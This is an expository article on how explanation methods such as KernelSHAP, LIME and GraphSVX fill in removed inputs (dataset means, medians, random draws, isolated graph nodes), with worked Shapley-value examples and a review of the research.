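# What to put in place of a removed input when explaining a model: dataset means, random values or disconnected nodes

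## Why a removed input needs a replacement

Perturbation-based explanation methods estimate how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to one of its predictions. An explainer (the program that produces the explanation) changes or removes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It uses these changes to compute an attribution, or score, for each input. Developers use attributions to debug a model and to check whether it relies on sensible evidence. A bank might use them to explain to a customer why its model rejected her application.

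Suppose a bank uses a model that scores loan applicants on their income, debts, age and years of credit history, and refuses those who score below some threshold. A refused applicant wants to know how her income affected her score. The model usually can't run without an income, so we can't simply delete hers and compare the new score with the old one. A linear model multiplies income by a weight and adds the product to the other terms, so it can't compute a total if income is missing. A neural network has the same problem because it repeats this kind of calculation many times. A decision tree that splits on income at $30,000 has no branch for an applicant whose income is unknown. If we enter zero instead, the model scores her as an applicant who earns nothing.

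Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish omission, where the explainer takes a feature out altogether, from occlusion, where it puts a reference value in the feature's place. They call omission impractical, because few models accept an unknown feature. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, start from the same fact: most models require every feature value, so anyone who wants to withhold one needs a convention for doing it. Occlusion has a cost of its own, which Du and colleagues illustrate with a photograph. Cover part of it with a green patch, and the patch may count as evidence for grass. (Later work on missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions that comes from the way of removing inputs, takes up this worry.)

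Some explanation methods remove a feature, such as income, by training a second model without it. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists several, including the 2009 version of IME, which trains a separate model for every subset of features. The number of models doubles with each additional feature. A more serious problem is that the second model did not produce the loan refusal being explained. It may have learned to rely on debts where the original relied on income, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, find it unsatisfying to treat its behaviour as an explanation of the original. The alternative is to use the original model, which needs a value in every field.

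### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. If an applicant has a high income and a long credit history, and either alone would secure the loan, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. Many explainers therefore remove inputs in groups. The inputs that remain form a coalition, and a value function, v, gives the model's output for each coalition.

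The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on the set S of employees who come to work, and ask how to divide the profit among them. The Shapley value is one answer. Take every order in which the employees could arrive, note how much the profit rises when employee i walks in, and average the rises. Written as a sum over all coalitions S that lack i, with n employees in total:

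φ_i = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Unlike a company, which still has a profit on a day when an employee stays home, a model has no output when some of an applicant's fields are missing. The designer of the explainer therefore has to define v for every coalition except the full one. The simplest definition keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and fills the other fields from a fixed list of replacement values, called the baseline.

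Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example small enough to do by hand. The model is f = (x₁ + x₂)³, and the input to explain is x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1. They replace any removed feature with 0. The right-hand column below, which is not in their example, shows the results when 1 replaces x₂ instead.

| Features kept | Output, replacements 0 and 0 | Output, replacements 0 and 1 |
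|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ only | 125 | 216 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 216 | 216 |

With two features there are two orders, so each gain has a weight of ½. For the replacements 0 and 0:

φ₁ = ½(125 − 0) + ½(216 − 1) = 170

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(216 − 125) = 46

Replacing the first feature with 0 and the second with 1 gives φ₁ = 215 and φ₂ = 0 by the same arithmetic. The second feature's value was already 1, so replacing it changes nothing and its score falls from 46 to 0. In both cases, the scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline (216 − 0 and 216 − 1), a property called efficiency in game theory.

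People often justify Shapley values by citing the theorem that they are the only way of dividing the total that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. The theorem is correct, but it applies only once someone has fixed v. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the many ways of defining v make this uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. That may be a little strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of averaging, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0 and 1 as the replacement for x₂.

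Thirty inputs make more than a billion coalitions, so practical explainers sample them. LIME, a widely used explainer, switches off random sets of inputs and runs the model on each perturbed version. It then fits a weighted linear model with one on/off variable per input and uses the coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with a particular set of weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that, with these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Both methods fit their regressions to the model's outputs on perturbed inputs, so the coefficients depend on the values the explainer puts in the switched-off fields.

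### The replacement sets the zero point

Linear models show most plainly what the replacement does. Let the output be a constant plus a sum of terms w_j x_j, one for each feature j, and let b_j be the replacement for feature j. Adding feature j to a coalition changes its term from w_j b_j to w_j x_j and leaves every other term alone. The gain is the same for every coalition, so averaging over coalitions does nothing, and the attribution is

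φ_j = w_j(x_j − b_j)

Suppose the bank's model is linear and adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and the applicant earns $40,000. If the replacement is zero, her income contributes 2 × (40 − 0) = +80 points. If the replacement is the average income in the bank's data, say $55,000, it contributes 2 × (40 − 55) = −30 points. Both figures are correct, because her income raises the score compared with having no income and lowers it compared with having an average one.

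The comparison with a replacement value is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues point out that the natural reading of a linear model, in which feature j contributes w_j x_j, implicitly uses zero as the replacement, and what zero stands for can be an arbitrary choice of coding. In their example, a linear model has gender among its features, and the prediction to explain is for a man. If male is coded as 0 and the replacement is zero, his gender scores 0, which suggests that being male makes no difference. Recoding male as 1 and adjusting the model to keep every prediction the same changes that score to −10.

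Scores still have a zero point when replacements are drawn at random, but it is a different one. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the example f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping x₁ and averaging the output over random draws of x₂ gives x₁ + ½, and the resulting score for x₁ is x₁ − ½. A feature whose value is 0 therefore scores −½, whereas it would score 0 if the replacement were fixed at zero. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that, in general, Shapley values distribute the difference between the model's output and a base quantity, which can be the output for one reference input or the average output over the data.

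This freedom is sometimes useful. Du and colleagues imagine someone who asks why the bank rejected his mortgage when his neighbour got one. The neighbour's file is then a sensible source of replacements. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then score zero, and the explanation covers only what she can change. They concede that in other situations no baseline is compelling. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which deals with a basic type of neural network, argues that most work has gone into computing Shapley values and too little into defining the baseline.

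### Removal is one choice out of three

When two explainers disagree about the same prediction, the replacement is only one possible culprit. Covert and colleagues examined 26 existing methods and found that three choices specify each of them: how the method removes features, what behaviour of the model it measures, and how it condenses the measurements into a result. Five of the methods look like this:

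| Explainer | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set to zero | one prediction | effect of removing one feature |
| PredDiff | random draws that fit the remaining features | one prediction | effect of removing one feature |
| LIME (images) | fixed default, such as grey pixels | one prediction | coefficients of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | random draws that ignore the remaining features | one prediction | Shapley value |
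| Permutation test | random draws that ignore the remaining features | error over the whole dataset | effect of removing one feature |

Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in how they remove a feature. Five methods that report Shapley values for a single prediction, including KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a version for decision trees), also differ only in how they remove features. KernelSHAP and the permutation test remove features in the same way but have nothing else in common.

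The three choices can be made separately in practice as well as in theory. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the longer version of the work, combines them in new ways to build more than 60 new explainers. Someone who objects to a dataset mean can therefore replace it and keep the rest of the explainer, including Shapley values. A fair test of a replacement also has to hold the measured behaviour and the summary fixed, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from any of the three choices.

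In Covert and colleagues' framework, a feature counts as removed only if changing its original value makes no difference to the output for the remaining features. A fixed replacement meets this requirement. Blurring part of an image does not, because large shapes such as mountains remain visible. LIME's procedure for tabular data also fails, because it replaces a removed category only with categories other than the original, so the original category still affects the result.

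### Graph neural networks

For a table of applicants, every removal rule specifies what to put in the empty field. In a graph, a node can also be disconnected. A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about nodes joined by edges. The nodes might be scientific papers joined by citations, with features that record which words occur in each paper's abstract. To explain a prediction about one paper, an explainer may score the paper's words or the papers around it.

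Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, which introduces an explainer for GNNs, describe each layer of such a network in three steps:

1. Message: the network computes a message for each pair of connected nodes from their current representations, which at the start are their features.
2. Aggregation: each node combines the messages from its neighbours into one.
3. Update: each node computes a new representation from the combined message and its old representation.

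After k layers, a node's prediction can depend on nodes up to k edges away and on nothing beyond them.

The effect of cutting an edge in a GNN depends on how the GNN aggregates messages. Suppose a node's three neighbours send it the messages 2, 4 and 9. Sum aggregation gives 15 and mean aggregation gives 5. Cutting the edge to the neighbour that sent the 9 lowers the sum to 6 and the mean to 3. It also raises the weight of each remaining message in the mean from a third to a half.

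Two other types of aggregation are common. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) use degree-normalised aggregation, which divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges. Graph attention networks (GATs) use attention aggregation, which computes a weight for each neighbour from the two nodes' representations and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Under both rules, as under the mean, cutting one edge increases the weights of the remaining neighbours, because the degree falls or the same total weight is shared among fewer neighbours. Only the sum leaves their weights unchanged. If the explainer keeps the edge and overwrites the neighbour's features, the neighbour still sends messages and still counts as a neighbour.

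GraphSVX scores features and nodes together, so Duval and Malliaros needed a way to remove each. They mention replacing a node's features with random or expected values, but choose to isolate the node from the graph. A feature has no edges to cut, so they set it to its mean over the dataset.

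## The case for the dataset mean

GraphSVX follows common practice when it sets a removed feature to its mean. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, observe that most explanation methods simulate ignorance of a feature by entering a default value such as the mean. Much of the appeal is that a fixed replacement lets the explainer find v(S) with a single run of the model. Averaging over random draws from the data requires one run per draw, so computation grows with the number of draws, as Izzo and colleagues note in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*.

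Using a fixed replacement such as the dataset mean, which needs only one model run per coalition, matters most when there are already many coalitions. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) compute Shapley values for the nodes of a graph without sampling coalitions. Because a GNN passes messages only between nearby nodes, their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, needs only 7,693 model runs for a molecule with 30 atoms, instead of more than a billion. Averaging over 100 random draws per coalition would raise that to 769,300, and the scores would become estimates that vary slightly each time, whereas a fixed replacement always gives the same scores.

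Using the mean also makes an explanation easy to understand. Fernández-Loría and colleagues look for sets of features that would reverse a decision if set to a default value. With the mean as the default, their explanation of a refused loan is that the bank denied credit because the applicant's annual income is below average. A manager who wants to know what happened can use that sentence as it is. A score averaged over 100 random applicants provides no single applicant for comparison.

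### Mean, zero or median

Many explainers replace removed inputs with zeros, which are often the dataset means. Developers commonly standardise features before they train a neural network, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each feature averages zero. If incomes average $55,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, the network receives an income of $40,000 as −0.75, and replacing that value with 0 gives the applicant an average income.

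Whether zero is a good baseline for a raw feature depends on what zero means for that feature. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) calls a zero baseline natural for features that record the words in a document, because 0 means that the word is absent. Its method uses gradients and removes nothing, but it still needs a baseline to measure from. The argument is weaker for dense features, which are seldom zero in the data. An age of zero describes a newborn, and zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

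Even for words, replacing a feature with 0 can mislead, because an absent word is already 0 and so always scores nothing. Yet a job application may fail because it never mentions a required qualification. Replacing the feature with its mean works better. In a linear model, an absent feature with weight w then scores w(0 − μ), where μ is the share of cases that have the feature. If 80% of applications mention the qualification, leaving it out scores −0.8w. If 1% do, it scores only −0.01w, which seems right.

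The median is less common than the mean but has some advantages for skewed data. If five applicants earn $30,000, $35,000, $40,000, $45,000 and $125,000, their mean income is $55,000, which is more than four of them earn, and their median income is $40,000. In the bank's linear model, the applicant on $40,000 scores −30 for her income against the mean, as before, but 0 against the median. Calling her income "below average" is true but misleading, since hers is the middle income of the five. For a yes/no feature, the median is the more common answer. For sparse word data, the median is nearly always 0, the same as the zero baseline.

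### How GraphSVX justifies its rule

Duval and Malliaros write the rule for features as

X′_v = M_F ⊙ X_v + (1 − M_F) ⊙ μ

Here X_v is the list of features of the node v whose prediction is being explained. M_F is a mask with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to remove, μ lists the features' means, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose v is a paper with the values (1, 0, 1) for three words whose means are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. The mask (1, 0, 0) turns its features into (1, 0.01, 0.3). The rule changes only v's features and leaves its neighbours' features as they are, so that a neighbour's effect doesn't also count towards a feature of v.

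Duval and Malliaros don't take the mean as their target. They want v(S) to be the average output over cases that share the kept values x_S, and they reach the mean by two approximations. Write X_R for the removed features and E for an average over the data:

E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R])

The first step assumes that the features are independent. If they are, the kept values carry no information about the removed ones, so the explainer can average the model's output over the removed features' overall distribution. The second step assumes that the model is linear, so this average equals the model's output when each removed feature is set to its mean.

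The independence assumption fails whenever features are correlated. Suppose applicants who earn $200,000 owe $300,000 on average, because they have large mortgages, while applicants in general owe $80,000. If we keep an income of $200,000 and remove the debts, the average that Duval and Malliaros set out to compute uses debts of around $300,000, but the mean rule uses $80,000. If the model subtracts a point for every $10,000 owed, the two versions of v(S) differ by 22 points. The mean rule also creates an applicant with a very high income and modest debts, and the bank may have seen few applicants like that. Researchers disagree about whether v(S) should respect such correlations, but under Duval and Malliaros's definition, the 22 points are an error. Cora, one of their test datasets, also violates the assumption. It consists of machine-learning papers, and an abstract that contains "neural"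 is far more likely than others to contain "network".

The linearity assumption is odder, because each layer of a GNN ends with a non-linear update. And if the GNN were linear in the node's features, the formula w_j(x_j − μ_j) would give every score directly, so coalitions of features would be unnecessary.

A defender of the mean can reply that the second step requires less than linearity. When features are independent, the average of a product such as x₁x₂ equals the product of the averages, so the mean rule gives the right v(S) even for a model that multiplies different features together. Such a model has interactions, so a feature's contribution depends on which coalition it joins. The mean rule goes wrong when the output is nonlinear in a single feature, as with squares, thresholds or saturation. Neural networks have many such nonlinearities, so the rule can still give the wrong v(S)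 for them.

### Little credit for being near the average

Any input that equals its fixed replacement scores zero, as absent words do under a zero baseline. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), which builds Shapley values into the layers of a neural network, proves that this property holds through every layer of its design. When the replacement is the mean, inputs equal to the mean score zero, and in a smooth model inputs near the mean score close to zero.

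If a removed input is replaced with its dataset mean, an input that already equals the mean gets a score of zero. For some questions that's the right answer. If someone asks what sets an applicant apart from the average applicant, an average income is no part of it. But suppose a model predicts whether a patient is healthy, and its output falls when body temperature is too high or too low. If the average temperature is 37°C, a patient at 37°C gets a score of zero for temperature, even though it may be a large part of why the model classifies him as healthy.

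GraphSVX uses this tendency to save time by discarding any feature whose value lies within λ standard deviations of its mean, where λ is a constant that the user sets. The filter's effect depends heavily on the type of feature. Cora has 1,433 word features, and when Duval and Malliaros generate artificial features to resemble them, they give each a 0.013 chance of being 1. A feature with that probability has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an absent word lies about 0.1 standard deviations below the mean and a present word lies almost 9 above it. For any λ between roughly 0.12 and 8.7, the filter drops all such words that are absent and keeps all that are present, which seems reasonable for sparse text.

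Discarding features whose values lie within λ standard deviations of the mean works badly for an evenly split yes/no feature. If the feature is coded as 0 and 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so both values lie exactly one standard deviation from the mean. Setting λ to 1 or more then discards the feature in every case, even if it strongly affects the model's output.

When Duval and Malliaros restored the features that the filter had discarded, those features accounted for an average of 5% of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Users who want mean-based scores can therefore filter for speed and lose little. The result is weak evidence that the features don't matter to the model, because the 5% was itself measured with the mean rule, which gives little credit to features near their means.

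### The average input and the average output

The linearity step can fail even with one feature and no noise. Suppose the model is f(x) = x², the feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we want to explain the output at x = 1. Replacing the feature with its mean, 0, changes the output from 1 to 0, so the feature's score is 1. If the explainer instead averages the output over the data, it gets 1, because both possible values give an output of 1. Removing the feature then leaves the output unchanged, so the score is 0.

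Every real case in this example produces an output of 1, whatever the value of the feature. The score of 1 comes entirely from comparing the case with an input of 0, which never occurs. GraphSVX is meant to compare a prediction with the average prediction, which is also 1 here, so the correct score is 0 and the mean rule is off by 1. A score of 1 would be defensible for an explainer meant to compare the case with the average input, since the function does depend on x and a score of 0 hides that.

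An income cut-off produces the same gap. Suppose the bank approves (1) anyone who earns more than $50,000 and refuses (0) everyone else, and the five applicants are the same as before. Only one of them gets a loan, so the average output is 0.2. But their mean income is $55,000, so the output for an applicant with that income is 1.

| Applicant's income | Output | Score against the mean | Score against the median | Score against the average output |
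|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| $125,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.8 |

In the mean column, the only applicant who gets a loan receives no credit for her income, although income is the model's only input. The median gives her credit but gives the refused applicant a score of 0. Any single replacement income falls on one side of the cut-off, and applicants on that side score 0 because the replacement doesn't change the model's decision.

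Yes/no features and categories raise a further problem, because their means are values that no case has. If a word appears in 1.3% of abstracts, its mean is 0.013, but the value for any single abstract is 0 or 1. Developers usually encode a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, known as one-hot encoding. Benzene has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, so averaging over its atoms gives an atom encoded as half carbon and half hydrogen. The GNN was trained only on whole atoms, so its training doesn't constrain how it handles this mixture. Using the most common category avoids the invented value, but it brings back the earlier bias, because every carbon atom in a molecule made mostly of carbon would score zero.

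Duval and Malliaros report one relevant check on the gap between f(E[X]) and E[f(X)] in a real GNN. The constant term in GraphSVX's fitted explanation is its estimate of the output when the explainer keeps nothing, with the node isolated and all its features at their means. If the approximation is good, the constant should match the model's average prediction, which for a well-trained classifier is close to the share of papers in each class. On Cora, the constant is within 0.02 of the actual share for all seven classes. The constants are 0.12, 0.10, 0.15, 0.27, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and the shares are 0.13, 0.09, 0.15, 0.29, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.07.

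This is a good result for the mean, but it covers only the empty coalition, and scores depend on all the others too. Cora is probably also an easy case. Its mean vector is close to all zeros, and when a network receives an isolated node with almost no words, it can base its prediction on little except how common each class is. A zero baseline might well have matched the class shares too.

### Filling whole nodes with the mean

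GraphSVX uses the mean for features only, but other explainers apply it to whole nodes. They leave a node connected and replace all its features with their means, so its messages are computed from average values.

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) was an early use of this rule. With a fixed probability, it replaces each node's features with the mean over all nodes, then runs the GNN on the result. It records which nodes it changed and whether the prediction moved significantly. After many runs, it fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The user learns, for example, how likely the prediction is to hold if a given neighbour is unchanged. Duval and Malliaros describe the node rule in the same way, but they don't mention that Vu and Thai also implemented other perturbations. Vu and Thai say the best choice may depend on the application,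 because the perturbed graph should stay close to the original.

Muschalik and colleagues also fill removed nodes with the mean, on similar grounds. They object to running the GNN on only the subgraph of kept nodes, arguing that GNNs adapt to the kind of graph they trained on, such as molecules, and perform poorly on isolated fragments. Filling keeps the graph's structure intact, but on molecules it still gives the GNN unfamiliar input, because the training data contained no atoms with averaged features. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, works with any masking rule under which distant nodes can't affect a node's representation, and they leave a comparison of these rules to future work.

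They also average each feature over the nodes of the graph they are explaining, rather than over the whole dataset. The two means are the same for a citation network, which is one large graph, but in a dataset of molecules each molecule gets its own reference. A carbon atom in benzene is compared with a reference that is half carbon, while the carbon atom in methane, which has one carbon and four hydrogens, is compared with one that is one-fifth carbon. The scores for the two atoms therefore have different zero points, so comparing them across molecules is risky.

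*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the same per-graph mean by default. The method runs the GNN on a limited number of coalitions, fits a compact approximation to the outputs and computes the Shapley values from it. Heidari and Rabusseau treat the baseline as a modelling decision for the user. They tested three baselines, each on 30 molecules with at most 20 atoms from Mutagenicity, a dataset of compounds that do or don't cause genetic mutations. The approximate scores closely matched the exact ones under all three, with cosine similarities (where 1 is a perfect match in direction) of 0.997 for the mean, 0.976 for zeros and 0.998 for ones.

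Each of those figures compares approximate with exact scores under a single baseline, so they don't show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the same test, the GNN's output had a standard deviation across coalitions of 0.20 with the mean, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. Filling every feature with 1 describes an atom that is every element at once, and the output then varies about thirty times as much as with the mean or zeros.

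On some graphs, replacing a node's features with the mean changes nothing. One example is BA-Shapes, a synthetic benchmark in which small house-shaped groups of nodes are attached to a larger random graph, and an explainer should pick out the house. Duval and Malliaros note that all its nodes have identical features. The mean therefore equals every node's features, and every node would score zero, although the GNN's predictions depend entirely on how the nodes are connected. This is the extreme case of the bias towards the average, and no fixed value based on the data can avoid it, because the mean, the median and the most common value are all the same.

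### Choosing a better fixed value

People who defend fixed replacements mostly accept these criticisms of the mean but say the user should pick a better value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that no single rule will suit every use. It may be enough to tell a manager that a loan applicant's income is below average. For an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan, the researchers suggest replacement values that match similar applicants whom the bank approved. In GraphSVX, which allows this kind of change directly, Duval and Malliaros propose replacing μ with the features of another node, or of an invented node that represents some class, to explain why the model treats two cases differently.

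Izzo and colleagues propose a general way to choose a baseline for models used to make decisions. They treat a feature as missing when the model's output gives the user no reason to decide either way. If a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, a neutral baseline is an applicant who scores exactly 0.5. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the threshold, so the attributions for someone who scores 0.3 total −0.2, the amount by which she fell short. If the average applicant scores 0.7, her attributions against the mean total −0.4, and half of that is the gap between the average score and the threshold, which is irrelevant to her refusal.

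Infinitely many applicants may score exactly 0.5, so Izzo and colleagues add a condition to choose among them. For a single-layer model it works like this:

1. Pick a number p between 0 and 1.
2. Set each feature that raises the score to the value that a share p of the data falls below. Set each feature that lowers the score to the value that a share 1 − p falls below.
3. Increase p from 0. Every feature moves in the direction that raises the score, so the score climbs from its minimum to its maximum and must pass through 0.5 on the way.

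At p = 0.4, for example, the baseline applicant has an income at the 40th percentile and debts at the 60th, so both are 10 percentile points worse than the median. At p = 0.5, every feature is at its median. The median baseline is therefore neutral only if the median applicant is exactly at the threshold.

Izzo and colleagues split networks with more layers into single-layer pieces and apply the procedure backwards from the output, which produces several baselines instead of one. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Their proof also requires every feature to have a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover yes/no features, for which the mean is least natural.

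Izzo and colleagues tested the neutral baseline against zeros, the average, random draws from the data, and the observation farthest from the case being explained. They used 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each, and the records of 29,351 credit-card clients. In one test they replaced the features that ranked highest under each method with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. Random draws did best on the synthetic data, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline, while the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data. They conclude that random draws and the neutral baseline rank features about equally well. In the other test they removed features step by step and tracked the model's confidence. Only the neutral baseline brought confidence steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. It had to end at zero, because they had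 chosen the baseline to have a score of 0.5, where confidence is zero by definition.

A more radical option is to learn the replacement values. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) treats them as parameters and fits them by minimising a loss. Fits from different starting points ended at similar values for all but a few inputs. On images, the learned values were more likely than zero, mean or blurred baselines to remove irrelevant background far from the object. The most direct evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the researchers built a decision tree simple enough for its structure to give the true Shapley values. The learned replacements came closer to these values than the other baselines did. For a dataset about people's incomes, the true Shapley values were not available, and the paper argued against the other baselines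 on the grounds that they sometimes produced abnormal-looking explanations.

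## The case for random draws from the data

An explainer that uses a fixed replacement, even a learned one, compares the case with a single substitute. It can instead try many substitutes and average the model's outputs. To remove an applicant's income, for example, it enters the incomes of other applicants in the data one at a time and averages the resulting scores.

With random draws, every replacement value is one that occurs in the data. A word is either present or absent in each draw, so the model never receives 0.013 of a word or an atom that is half carbon and half hydrogen. The averaging is done on the model's outputs, so the result reflects any thresholds and curves in the model. Random draws therefore give the true average output in the approval example with the $50,000 cut-off and in the x² model, where the mean rule did not.

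When random draws from the data replace removed inputs, the scores are measured from the model's average output. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of a driver's probability of crashing his car. The scores add up to the difference between that probability and the mean for everyone with a licence.

### Four kinds of draw

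Explainers draw replacements in several ways, and Covert and colleagues give a formula for each. In the table, S is the set of kept features and R the set of removed ones. The right-hand column shows what happens when the explainer keeps an income of $200,000 and removes the applicant's debts and age.

| Kind of draw | Value function | Where the debts and age come from |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, U_R) ], where every value in feature j's range is equally likely for U_j | anywhere between the lowest and highest values in the data |
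| Independent draws | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z_R) ], where each Z_j follows feature j's own distribution | debts from one random applicant, age from another |
| Marginal sampling | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] | both from the same random applicant |
| Conditional sampling | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S ] | both from a random applicant who also earns $200,000 |

The argument that random draws use real values doesn't apply to uniform noise. If one applicant owes $10 million, half of all uniform draws will exceed $5 million. Independent draws use real values but can give a 20-year-old the mortgage of a 50-year-old. Marginal sampling keeps the removed features consistent with each other and breaks only their links with the kept ones, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. If all the features are independent, the methods in the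 last three rows of the table are equivalent.

KernelSHAP uses marginal sampling. It takes K rows from the training data and computes

v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k f(x_S, x_R^k)

where x_R^k holds the removed features' values in row k. Each coalition costs K model runs instead of one, and the result is still an estimate. Its typical error is σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. In the approval example the outputs are 0 or 1 and average 0.2, so σ is 0.4. A hundred draws give an error of about 0.04, and reducing that to 0.004 takes 10,000. An explainer can make its scores repeatable by using the same 100 rows for every coalition, but the scores then depend on which 100 it picked.

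Conditional sampling is harder, because the data may contain nobody else who earns exactly $200,000. Sundararajan and Najmi find it highly sensitive to sparse data. If an explainer uses only exact matches and no two applicants share an income, debt or credit history, keeping any one feature leaves only the applicant herself, so v(S) equals her own score as soon as the first feature is added. Each feature is equally likely to be added first, so they all get the same attribution, however the model uses them.

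Practical versions therefore estimate the conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues offer several ways to do this, including fitting a normal distribution and giving more weight to rows that resemble the case being explained. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train a neural network to generate the missing values. With any of these methods, the explanation depends on the quality of a second model.

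### A feature and its copy

Marginal and conditional sampling disagree most plainly about a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Their features are 0 or 1, but the arithmetic is easier if the features average zero:

| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
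|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | 0 | x₁ |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Only the third row differs. If the explainer keeps x₂ and draws the first feature from the whole dataset, the output averages 0. If it draws the first feature from cases with the same x₂, it always gets x₁ back, because the two are equal. The Shapley values are

marginal: φ₁ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − 0) = x₁ and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = 0

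conditional: φ₁ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2 and φ₂ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2

Suppose the bank's file records income in both dollars and euros, but its model uses only the dollar column. For the applicant on $40,000, whose income scored −30 against the average, marginal sampling gives the dollar column −30 and the euro column 0, while conditional sampling gives each column −15. If the bank adds a column in yen, the conditional scores become −10 each. Adding columns that the model never uses can therefore shrink the score of the column it does use.

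### Removal as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues conclude from this example that v(S) should be defined by marginal sampling. The paper that introduced KernelSHAP had defined it as a conditional average and treated marginal draws as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to try to "improve" on marginal draws with better conditional estimates, as Aas and colleagues did.

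Their argument separates an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers in the model's input fields. The fields cause the output, and no other causal knowledge is necessary. To ask what income does to the score, we set the income field to $200,000 and see what happens. Typing a number into that field doesn't change the debts field, so the debts should keep their usual distribution. Observing that someone earns $200,000 is different, because it tells us that she probably has a large mortgage. In the notation of the causality researcher Judea Pearl, who writes do(·) for setting a variable by hand,

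E[ output given do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

which is the marginal formula. For this reason many papers call marginal scores "interventional" and conditional ones "observational".

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional sampling on linear models, using simulated data and 10,299 records from smartphone motion sensors. They took w_j(x_j − μ_j) as the true score. Marginal sampling gives exactly this for any linear model, so conditional sampling could not have done better, and marginal scores were closer to the true score on both datasets. The experiments show how far conditional scores differ from the formula, but they don't settle the dispute over whether the formula is the right target.

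### Staying on the data

Aas and colleagues interpret v(S) differently, as the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the kept features. The conditional average is the best guess in that it has the smallest expected squared error. For example, someone who knows only that an applicant earns $200,000 would expect her debts to be larger than average. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

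Frye and colleagues' second objection is that marginal sampling combines parts of two cases and may create an impossible one, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. On images of handwritten digits, it produces a few strokes of one digit scattered with pixels from another. Training does not constrain the model's outputs on such inputs, so averaging those outputs is "garbage-in-garbage-out".

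One test used data for which the correct explanation was known. Each of 10,000 cases has 20 features, normally all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. Explanations based on marginal sampling did not do this for a quarter of outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling failed far less often.

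Marginal sampling can create an outlier from a normal input by keeping some features that equal 1 and filling in the rest from a case where they equal 0. An outlier detector reacts only to broken correlations, so this is about the worst case for marginal sampling. The case is realistic, since banks use such detectors to look for fraud.

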